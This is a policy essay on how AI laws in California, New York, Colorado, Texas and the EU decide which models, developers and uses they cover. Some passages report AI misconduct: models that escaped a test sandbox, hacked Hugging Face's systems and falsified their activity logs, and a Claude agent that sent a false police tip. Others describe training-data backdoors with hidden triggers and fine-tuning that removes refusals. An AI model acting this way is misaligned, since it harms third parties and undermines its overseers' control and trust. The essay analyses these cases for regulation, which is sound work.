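- A company guards a training method badly, and a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own.
- A company hires people without proper checks, and one of them sabotages its safety systems.
- A company quietly abolishes an internal body that was meant to prevent such failures.
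- A company uses a model in-house to trade on financial markets, where the risk also depends on the staff and other software involved.
- A company has one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but knows no secrets about biological weapons, and a weaker model that does know some. The two together could be much more dangerous than either alone.

California's law addresses part of this by requiring large developers to explain how they manage internal use and protect unreleased parameters, but it does not require the same for training methods. A stolen method could be worth more to a thief than a stolen model, since it would improve every model the thief trained afterwards.

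Entity-based rules also avoid the question of when a model is new, such as whether Fable 5.2 is a new model or an update of Fable 5. California requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide what is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies found in any of their models, and report big decisions in between.

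### Revenue, research spending and training cost

California measures a developer's size by revenue. Its frontier AI bill originally relied on compute alone. A committee then added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and the legislature later raised it to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The total covers the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue.

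Revenue is easy to check because companies already record it for tax. It also roughly indicates whether a company can afford the paperwork. But it is a poor measure of danger, since the money may come from products unrelated to AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cautioned against thresholds based on the developer, such as its number of employees, because they "may inadvertently ignore key players", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The report suggested that training compute might be the most attractive option, and the legislature used both kinds of threshold.

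Research spending is a better guide to who is doing frontier work. It includes researchers' pay and failed experiments, which a count of training compute may leave out, and it covers a company that trains many medium-sized models instead of one huge one. But it is harder to audit. If a company uses the same data centre to train models and to answer customers' questions, it has to decide how much of the cost is research, and honest accountants could disagree about the amount.

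The cost of training a single model is a narrower measure than a developer's total spending. The vetoed SB 1047 at first had only a compute threshold. Critics pointed out that compute would keep getting cheaper, so the bill would eventually cover many ordinary models. Its sponsors therefore limited the bill to models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million.

A fixed cost threshold solves that problem but creates the opposite one. Suppose each dollar buys 49% more computing every year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for recent chips, and the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. The cost of that ability then falls by a factor of about 4.5 each year (1.49 × 3), so after two years a developer could match a $100 million model for about $5 million. The law would cover the original model but not the newer one, even though both are equally capable.

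### Five examples

The table applies the three tests to invented developers. The revenue column shows only whether a company would meet California's $500 million test. The company would also need to have trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold.

| Developer | Revenue above $500 million | Research spending above $1 billion | One model costing over $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
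| A start-up with no revenue that spends $1.5 billion a year on research, including a $200 million training run | No | Yes | Yes |
| A retailer with $50 billion in revenue that spends $300 million on AI research, including one $120 million model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A foreign developer with $200 million in revenue that spends $300 million on research and trains its best model for $6 million | No | No | No |
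| A charity that receives $1.2 billion in donations and spends it all on research, including a $150 million model | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| A company whose revenue for the year passes $500 million at the end of June, when it also raises its research budget from $800 million to $1.2 billion and plans a $150 million model | From January | From June | From June, if planned costs count |

The start-up's training run would probably cross the compute threshold, so California would treat the company as a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a short report on each new model, with details such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. It would not need a safety framework, although it could easily afford one. At the invented price of $5 million used earlier, a framework and an audit would take about 0.3% of its research budget.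 Revenue is a poor measure of what a company can pay when investors fund it. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness. It counts AI spending, but a developer also needs more than $50 million in revenue to reach the second tier, so a start-up with no sales would stay in the lowest tier even if it spent $10 billion.

Who owns the start-up also matters. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines an affiliate as any person, including an individual, who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. A cloud company's revenue would count if it bought the whole start-up, but not if it held only a fifth of the shares, which would probably not give it control. If the start-up's founder controlled both it and an airline, the airline's revenue would count too.

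The retailer would count as a large frontier developer under California's law if its model were general-purpose and above the compute threshold. A model that only predicted demand for groceries would not qualify, whatever it cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would not cover the retailer in either case. That seems wrong if its model turns out to be good at hacking, because a retailer probably has less experience handling such a model than an AI laboratory does.

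The foreign developer resembles DeepSeek. In its December 2024 technical report on V3, DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, assuming that a chip rents for $2 an hour. That is less than a seventeenth of SB 1047's proposed threshold. The estimate excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, so it is not the full cost of developing the model. A test of research spending would count that earlier work, but outsiders do not know what it cost.

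The developer's nationality would not exempt it, because New York's act applies to models that anyone develops, deploys or operates in the state, even in part. But the low compute would exempt it. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) noted in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that DeepSeek's latest models at that time fell below the threshold. CAISI's tests had indicated that they were far easier to hijack, or to talk out of their safeguards, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A cheap model may therefore be more open to misuse than an expensive one, since its developer may have spent less on protecting it.

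Non-profits have no general exemption from New York's act, because its definition of a person includes any "nongovernmental organization". The state's accredited colleges and universities are exempt, but only for academic research. How the act treats the charity could therefore depend on whether donations count as "gross revenues", a term the act does not define, and a court might have to decide. A spending test avoids this question because it does not matter where the money came from.

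The company that crosses the line in June would not become a large developer until January, because the state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. It might release two generations of models in those six months without needing a safety framework. But using the previous year's revenue lets every developer work out on 1 January which duties it has for the year. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording would cover the company as soon as its planned spending passed $1 billion, but a regulator would have to find out about the plan.

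### Objections to counting money

Revenue is a poor measure of danger, but the state laws use it only to decide how heavy a frontier developer's duties should be. Research spending is more closely related to risk, because it pays for the compute, staff and experiments that produce new abilities. McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's training compute also supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, because a $1 billion spending test would almost certainly have covered Anthropic and all its models, including those trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

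Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried about cheap models that are dangerous even though they are not the best. If many developers behind the frontier could make models that help people build biological weapons, rules for the biggest spenders would not be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a second set of entity-based rules might work while there were few such developers, but doubt that this would last. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might fail without close cooperation between countries. They favor heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure, and admit they "do not have any very good answer" to the rest of the problem.

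This objection has become stronger because open-weight models now catch up so quickly that large companies have a new ability to themselves only briefly. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading companies would still need their own rules because they will be the first to encounter new risks, such as a model that deceives its developers during training. That is a good argument for regulating large developers, but it does not address small developers that copy their models.

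A developer could also stay below the line by dividing its research among several subsidiaries, each spending $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that American law has long dealt with such avoidance. Courts can look past a company that exists only to shield its owners, and banking regulators consider who controls a firm as well as who formally owns it. So few companies could plausibly be at the frontier that a sudden reorganisation would attract attention. New York's act also treats a "group of persons acting in concert" as one person, which might cover separate companies that shared a training run.

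Honest disagreement about how to classify costs is harder to deal with, but it matters only near the line. Whether another $200 million counts as research or as customer service makes no difference for a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI research, but it would decide whether the law applied to one that spends $950 million. Companies near the line would have a reason to classify costs in their own favor, and regulators would have to read their accounts closely.

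### Who the state laws cover so far

Singer and colleagues, in their November 2026 report for Carnegie, say that deciding which companies to cover is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. There is still no official public answer. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

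The Brookings estimate is hard to reconcile with Brookings's statement that no current model meets the compute threshold, which it puts several orders of magnitude above current training runs. If that were true, few of the companies it names would have any duties, because revenue alone does not bring a company under the law. But by October 2025, outside analysts thought that a few models had crossed the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, according to Singer and Phillips-Robins. Brookings seems to have counted the large companies that build advanced AI and assumed that all of them meet the compute test.

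Companies' own behaviour is better evidence of which developers the law covers. California's SB 53 does not require developers to register, but it requires large ones to publish a safety framework. The website TensorFeed reports that Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and that OpenAI published a similar document in May 2026. Both companies kept separate voluntary policies, which they can change whenever they like. The compliance documents suggest that both companies think the law applies to them, since they would otherwise have little reason to write them.

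New York will soon provide something closer to a list. The state opened a registration website on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers have until 1 January to register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must do so. That is the reporter's reading of the law. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that neither the act nor the state's announcement names any company.

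The New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the state to publish, from January, the names of the large developers that have filed. The list may be incomplete, because the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for a company that earns at least $500 million. But registered companies share the cost of running the state's AI office, so they may have a reason to report a rival that hasn't filed. Smaller frontier developers do not have to register, so a start-up with a huge training run and no revenue would not appear on the list.

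## Can the way AI is used, or how many people use it, draw the line?

Rules based on compute, tested ability or the developer's size would have left out Earnest's loan models, but a rule based on use would have covered them because they helped decide who got a loan. Lawmakers can also look at a model's *reach*, meaning how many people or businesses rely on it. A model with ordinary abilities can do a lot of damage if hundreds of millions of people use it.

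### How a use-based rule works

Legislators list the kinds of decision that can seriously affect someone's life, then give duties to whoever uses AI to make them. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the state's 2024 AI act, covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. A company has duties under the statute if it uses AI to rank job applicants, but not if it uses the same AI only to schedule meetings.

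The duties therefore apply where people are likely to be harmed, whether the tool is a simple scoring formula or a frontier model. The list also goes out of date slowly. A 2015 statute covering hiring and lending would still cover the tools used for those purposes today, whereas a compute threshold based on the largest models of 2015 would now be far too low.

Drawing the line by use works best when a tool has one purpose, as a credit model does. An employer that gives all its staff a general-purpose chatbot cannot say in advance which of their thousands of requests will affect someone's chance of getting a job.

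### The Texas bill and the job advert

HB 1709, which Republican representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced in Texas in December 2024, shows how hard it is to write a rule for general-purpose AI based on how it is used. Fortune (2025) contrasted the bill's focus on discrimination with the focus on catastrophe in California's vetoed SB 1047. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709* listed 13 areas, including jobs, credit, housing, parole and voting. It would have covered any AI system that was a "substantial factor" in a decision that materially affected someone's access to these things, or their cost or terms. Deployers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, adopt a risk policy before using the system, and assess its impact every year.

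Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill would have covered a huge number of harmless activities. In their example, a small business advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advert, and people who never see it are unlikely to apply, so the algorithm affects access to employment. The business might need an impact assessment just to post the advert. It might also need one if it asked a chatbot to help write the job description.

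The bill's text only partly supports this. It exempted small businesses, so the one in the example would have had no duties. A substantial factor also had to weigh more heavily in the decision than any other factor, which a chatbot's draft of a job description would rarely do. The advert is a closer case for a large employer. The platform's algorithm plays no part in deciding whom to hire, but it almost entirely determines who sees the advert. The bill did not specify which decision counted, so employers would have had to wait for a court to settle it.

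The bill may also have been too narrow. Its definition of a consumer left out anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context", so a court might have excluded job applicants, even though jobs were on the list.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's wider objection is that deployers would have had to answer technical questions that even AI researchers find difficult, and that senior managers would have taken control of how staff used AI, discouraging experiments. The bill limited the burden on deployers by requiring an assessment to include only what they could reasonably know, and by letting one assessment cover several similar systems. But a new assessment was due within 90 days of any deliberate change that increased the risk of discrimination, and an employer that rented a model could hardly tell which of the developer's updates had done that.

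Texas legislators stopped considering HB 1709 in March 2025, though proposals with the same basic framework had appeared in at least a dozen states. The Texas governor's office later announced that he was signing a different AI bill, HB 149.

### Colorado's narrower wording

Defenders of use-based rules can reply that more carefully worded rules would solve the problem of the job advert, and Colorado's new statute supports them. It excludes advertising, marketing and search, as well as tools used only to draft, translate or summarise material for human review. It also covers only technology that processes personal data to help make a judgement about an individual, and a job description is not about an individual.

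Narrower wording also leaves out some harms. If an algorithm showed adverts for well-paid jobs mostly to men, the statute would not apply, though discrimination law might. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) lists other exemptions, including most duties of health-care organisations and many uses of AI to prevent fraud.

The Colorado statute, however, is broader than the Texas bill in one respect. It can apply to a tool even if other factors matter more to the decision, as long as the tool is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking applicants. California's rules are narrower than Colorado's on this point, since they cover only tools that largely replace human judgement. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a tool does not do that if a person understands its output, considers it along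 with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

The table applies the three texts to a large employer.

| Use of AI | Texas HB 1709 (not enacted) | Colorado statute | California rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A platform's algorithm chooses who sees a job advert | Possibly covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| A chatbot drafts a job description | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
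| A tool ranks applicants, and a recruiter reads the CVs and chooses | Covered only if the ranking outweighs every other factor | Covered if the ranking affects the choice | Not covered if the recruiter meets the test above |
| A tool rejects applicants and nobody checks | Covered, if applicants count as consumers | Covered | Covered |

The ranked list is probably the most common of these, and the hardest to judge, because nobody can see how much the ranking influenced the recruiter. Colorado's draft rules presume influence if the tool's output was about the applicant, the recruiter looked at it, and the outcome was consistent with it. The law firm Fisher Phillips gives the example of a recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list.

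Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this confuses correlation with causation. Suppose a recruiter judges 100 applicants from their CVs, then finds that the tool's recommendations match those judgments in 90 cases. The presumption would apply to all 90, even though the tool changed nothing. The more accurate the tool and the recruiter are, the more often this will happen.

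The objection is correct, but the employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter reviewed the evidence independently. Without the presumption, the state's attorney general would have to prove what influenced the recruiter, using records that the employer controls. It seems fair to ask the employer to keep those records, although doing so for every applicant will cost money. At the October hearing on the draft, EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

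### Flaws from training

Another problem is that some faults enter a model during training, where its users cannot see them, and better wording cannot solve that. Suppose a general-purpose model makes a serious mistake in one of every 100,000 requests. An employer that tests it with 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of seeing the mistake. If customers send the model a total of 10 million requests a day, it makes the mistake about 100 times a day.

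Deliberate faults are even harder to find. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe attacks in which someone plants malicious text in the training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. An employer's tests would almost certainly not include that trigger. They also point out that a model might deceive or defraud its own users, and that it makes little sense to hold those users responsible for preventing this.

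A use-based law can also give duties to developers. Colorado requires them to describe the training data and the tool's known limitations to deployers. But a developer that has never looked for a hidden trigger would not know of one to report. The duty also applies only if the developer marketed, configured or licensed the tool for important decisions. If an employer set up an ordinary chatbot to score applicants, against the developer's terms of use, the law would still cover the employer, but the developer would probably not have to give it any documentation.

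Liability may give developers a better reason to look for flaws. In discrimination lawsuits, Colorado's statute divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and it voids some contract terms that would shift that liability. A developer whose training data caused the discrimination could therefore have to pay, unless the deployer used the tool outside its documented purpose.

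Another reply is that human review can correct a bad decision even if no one knows what caused it. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) explains that under the August draft, the reviewer would have to be able to work without the tool's help and finish within 45 days. Review would help an applicant whom a biased model had rejected, but not one whose records the model had sent to a criminal, because there would be no decision to review.

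Companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support, can also do harm without making any decision about anyone. A teenager may become dependent on a chatbot, or the chatbot may respond badly when someone talks about suicide. Colorado passed a separate law on chatbots in 2026. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, chatbot operators must estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from simulated emotional dependence, and have procedures for responding to suicide and self-harm. A list of uses covers only the ones legislators thought of, and general-purpose models keep making new ones possible.

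### How the EU counts users

A rule based on reach counts a model's users, so legislators don't have to predict what people will do with the model. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria the European Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. The act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of registered end users also counts, but the act sets no threshold for it.

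Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model that crosses the compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, while reaching 10,000 business users is only one piece of evidence for the Commission to consider when it decides whether a model poses that risk.

It is also unclear whether the Commission could designate a popular model with modest abilities as posing systemic risk. The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so the provider could argue that its model has no such capabilities. The EU's Joint Research Centre has proposed a broader method for measuring reach, which includes risks such as bias that matter once many people use a model, whether or not it is at the frontier.

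The number of business users can also be misleading. A model used by 10,000 freelance translators would meet the presumption, but one used by 50 banks with 100 million customers between them would not.

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, instead applies its strictest duties to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of people who use its search function at 159.1 million, about three and a half times the threshold. OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's risks, submit to independent audits and provide access to data. It has until the end of December to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT,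 Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

These duties belong to the service, so they will continue if OpenAI replaces the model behind it with a smaller one. But they apply to the search function, so they may not cover other uses of ChatGPT, such as a conversation about loneliness in which it never searches the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins to supervise the service.

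### Harm from ordinary models

The simplest reason to count users is that small risks add up. Suppose a companion chatbot seriously harms one in every 100,000 of its users each year. It would harm about one person every ten years if it had 10,000 users, but about 3,000 people every year if it had 300 million. The model could be the same in both cases, so a test of its abilities would not show the difference.

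Measuring a model's reach can also reveal the risk that many companies relying on it will make the same mistakes. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse a given good applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model in the same way and make the same mistakes, the chance is 1 in 10. For real lenders, the chance would fall somewhere in between, because their data and policies differ.

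The lenders make the same number of mistakes in both cases, but with a shared model the same people are refused everywhere. No lender could discover this from its own records, because each refuses 10% of good applicants either way. A use-based rule that made each lender assess its own decisions could therefore miss the problem. Somebody would have to compare results across lenders or examine the model they share.

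Attacks spread in a similar way. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a new way to hijack a widely used system could disrupt businesses across the economy, even if the model could not cause a catastrophe by itself. Toner and Fist report that their workshops also discussed a model's "level of integration into society" as a possible criterion, based on the EU's rule for large platforms.

### Dangerous models with few users

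The number of users is a poor measure of how much damage one user could do. Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from the public because of its skill at writing exploits, and at first gave it to just over 50 organisations. That is about half a percent of the number at which the EU presumes a model has high market impact. A model that a company uses only internally has no outside users.

The users of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 are also hard to count, because they do not have to register. Even for an online service, a count of registered users leaves out anyone who uses it without an account.

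Reach also can't be measured until people are using a system. By the time a companion chatbot has 45 million users, some of them may already depend on it, but its operator can still change how it behaves for everyone. The developer of a dangerous model can't change stolen copies in this way.

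## Which systems belong on both sides of the line?

Suppose a start-up builds a hiring tool on Claude Fable 5.2, and an employer in Chicago buys it. The tool contains a frontier model and helps make decisions about people, so it comes under both the rules for frontier models and the rules for AI used in such decisions. Other systems, such as a narrow model that designs proteins, could do serious harm but come under neither set. Some systems will fall under both sets or neither, whichever criterion lawmakers choose.

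### A frontier model in a hiring tool

Anthropic is responsible for any frontier duties that apply to Fable. Illinois makes the employer responsible for discriminatory effects and for telling workers about the AI, even though the start-up designed the tool. If the employer were in Colorado, the start-up would also have to document the tool from January 2027. In the EU, the start-up will have most of the duties for a high-risk system, but only from December 2027.

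If the tool rejected women more often than equally qualified men, the cause could be Fable's training, the start-up's instructions or the employer's settings. An investigator could run CVs that differ only in the names through Fable alone, then through the start-up's standard product, and then through the product with the employer's settings. If the difference between men and women appeared only in the last run, the employer's settings would be the cause. Each company controls part of the evidence, so the investigator would need help from all three.

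A rejected applicant in Illinois would normally bring a claim against the employer, which could then try to recover the money from the start-up under their contract. Colorado's statute divides liability between developer and deployer by fault. The EU's AI Act leaves responsibility for harm after deployment largely unresolved, according to research cited in *Beyond Training*. The EU's new directive on defective products covers software, but it provides compensation for injuries and damaged property, so a rejected applicant would have to rely mainly on discrimination law.

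The European Commission's guidelines do explain who counts as the provider of the underlying model. If Anthropic supplied Fable to the start-up in the United States, and the start-up then sold its tool in Europe, Anthropic would still be Fable's provider there. But if Anthropic's terms had clearly ruled out European use and the start-up sold its tool there anyway, the start-up would become the provider of both Fable and its own tool. It would then need to summarise training data it had never seen and protect parameters it did not hold.

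### A model that never leaves its developer

A laboratory could also use an unreleased model to sort its own job applications. Under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model is "placed on the market" if its developer uses it for internal processes that affect people's rights in the EU, or that are essential to a product or service for others. The laboratory's model could therefore count as being on the market even though no customer could buy it.

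A recital in the AI Act exempts "purely internal processes" that do neither of these things. A model that summarised staff meetings would probably be exempt, but one that moderated users' posts would not. The hardest case is a model that helps to design its successor. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, considers it an open question whether the act applies to such a model.

The best argument that the act applies to these models is that they need access to code, data and computing power to do research, so the developer has to build them into a larger system. The same recital treats a developer's model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. However, the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. The exemption for internal processes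 also applies "in any case", which a company could read as overriding the rule about larger systems. Pistillo considers the argument about larger systems stronger than the argument for coverage based on a broad reading of "placing on the market", but only a court can settle whether the act applies.

American state laws deal with internal use more directly. A large developer must review its risk assessments and safeguards before it uses a frontier model "extensively internally". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that neither California nor New York defines "extensively". A model might go from helping a few researchers to writing most of the company's code without anyone ever deciding to deploy it.

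Internal models can also change quickly. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further on company data and connect it to new tools every day in February. If the company's own criteria treated each change as minor, it would not have to disclose any of them separately. California requires summaries of internal risk assessments every three months, but according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule". The summaries are confidential and need not include the underlying test data. Companies often use internal versions that comply with any request, so tests of the public version may reveal little about the one staff use.

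In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

California's law did not require OpenAI to report the incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that nobody had died or been injured, the harm was not catastrophic, and the law excludes this kind of safety test. The last reason is less certain. The law requires developers to report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, and it excludes only tests "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was about hacking, and Mission Local reports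 that the agents falsified parts of their activity logs, so a prosecutor could argue that the exclusion did not apply. The prosecutor would still have to prove the increase in catastrophic risk.

OpenAI itself disclosed the incident and has since asked California to extend the law to models in training and testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier bills, told Mission Local that he believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. If Hugging Face wanted compensation, it would have to use ordinary law, and OpenAI would hold most of the evidence.

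Internal use often begins well before release. Pistillo cites an estimate from METR that in February and March 2026, the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audits include internal use because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. Regulators may lack the staff to do much of this auditing themselves. When the EU's enforcement powers began in August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

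### Yesterday's frontier

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average and by four to seven months in hacking, according to the latest measurements from Epoch AI and AISI. The lag is longer for models that run on a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one top-end gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the best models from six to 12 months earlier. That estimate is more than a year old, and the lag may be longer in real work because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks.

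OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. If these lags hold, open-weight models will match its hacking skills between January and April 2027, and a home computer could run a model of similar general ability between March and September 2027.

By then, GPT-6 Astra's legal status in Europe might have changed even though its abilities will not have. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. If the Commission has designated a model individually, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, with new reasons. The guidelines set out no similar procedure for a model that was classified because it passed the compute threshold and has since fallen behind. Its provider can dispute the classification when it first notifies the Commission, which is when the model is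 likely to be most advanced relative to others. In the three American states, a model above the threshold stays above it regardless of its age.

Whether an old model *should* leave the category depends on the duty. Reporting duties can lapse once researchers know a model well, but limits on who may use it for hacking should last longer. Even after an open-weight model matches the old one, running it may take expensive chips and some skill. Many criminals have neither, so unrestricted online access to the old model would still help them. Once an equally capable model runs on a home computer, restrictions on the old one achieve much less, and the developer would do more good by spending that money on fixing vulnerable software.

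The wording of a law can also exempt a model too early. If developers could ignore any danger that another AI model already posed, each company could cite its competitors' models to excuse the same danger in its own. California's law prevents this by letting a developer disregard the risk from information only if that information is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. If a textbook explains how to make a poison, the developer need not count the same explanation from its own model, but it must count it if the only other source is a rival's chatbot.

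Someone who downloads an open-weight model and uses it to commit a crime is responsible under criminal law. Cloud companies and other platforms may be able to refuse that person service, but not if the model runs at home.

### Narrow but dangerous models

Biological design tools learn from DNA or protein sequences and suggest new ones. They can help researchers develop medicines, but a sufficiently advanced one could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Most cannot hold a conversation or write software, so they are not general-purpose.

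President Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate threshold for these models. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reports that the order covered any model trained mainly on biological sequence data using more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the figure for general models. By the standard formula, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of DNA would take 1.2 × 10²³ operations, just over the threshold. A lower figure makes sense because all of a narrow model's training goes toward one subject, while a language model's is spread across many.

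The order is no longer in force, and the current frontier laws leave narrow models out. California's law applies only to models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A biological model would fail that test even if it took 10²⁷ operations to train. The Commission's guidelines also use a figure of 10²³, but to identify general-purpose models. A model above that figure counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks does not. The guidelines give the example of a weather model trained with 10²⁴ operations.

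California's law could still apply if a frontier model operated a biological design tool. For example, the model might take instructions from someone with no training in biology, run the tool and interpret its results. The model's developer would have to consider that risk if the model contributed materially to the harm. The tool's maker would have no duties under the law, even if the tool did the hardest part.

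For now, the defences are mostly outside the tools, in criminal laws on biological weapons and checks by companies that make DNA. A California bill would require AI models to follow federal screening standards against biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Toner and Fist thought governments would probably have to manage the risks from narrow models too, but that a single set of rules might not cover everything. A separate rule for biological models seems better than widening the definition of "frontier" to include them, because it could specify the dangerous data without covering weather models.

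### When someone else changes the model

Companies often train an existing model further for their own purposes. The Commission's guidelines treat such a company as the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

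The model in the earlier example, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A third of that is 1.2 × 10²⁵. If the number of parameters stays the same, compute rises in proportion to the data, so the modifier would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion further tokens.

If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original model took, the guidelines use a third of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The table applies the test to three modifications of the example model.

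| Extra training data | Extra compute | Share of original | Provider if the original's compute is known? | Provider if it is unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of legal documents | 2.4 × 10²² | 0.07% | No | No |
| 2 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 13% | No | Yes |
| 6 trillion tokens | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, the modifier has extra duties only because the original developer kept a number secret. That is odd, since the modification is the same in both cases.

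A company that becomes the provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the new model. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change. The Commission accepts that few modifications are this large today.

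The one-third threshold is much too high to catch the modification governments have most reason to fear, which is training an open-weight model to stop refusing harmful requests. That takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that this training significantly changes the systemic risk, but it would first have to find the person responsible. Several companies could also modify a model in turn without any of them crossing the threshold. If each added 30% to the compute of the version it received, three of them would more than double the total compute.

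The vetoed SB 1047 instead set a fixed threshold, covering anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. California's current law has no separate threshold for modified models. It defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", so a company that added 5 × 10²⁵ operations to someone else's frontier model would probably not qualify. In that case, nobody would have frontier duties for the modified model, though the original developer would still have them for its own version.

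### Agents and groups of models

*Beyond Training* argues that an agent's abilities depend on its tools, memory and surrounding software as much as on the model. For example, a model that can only write text cannot send a message to the police, but it can if someone connects it to a web browser.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent false information to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders in July 2026. Haiku was one of Anthropic's smaller models and about nine months old at the time. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

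The incident required only access to a website and too little supervision, not the abilities of a frontier model. A frontier law would not have required a report even if Haiku had been above the threshold, because nobody was hurt. Laws on automated decisions would not have applied either, since Haiku was not deciding about anyone's job or loan. Anthropic was both developer and deployer, so it was at least clear who was responsible. If a customer had built the agent, Anthropic would have been responsible for the model's tendencies, while the customer would have chosen the agent's tools and how closely to watch it.

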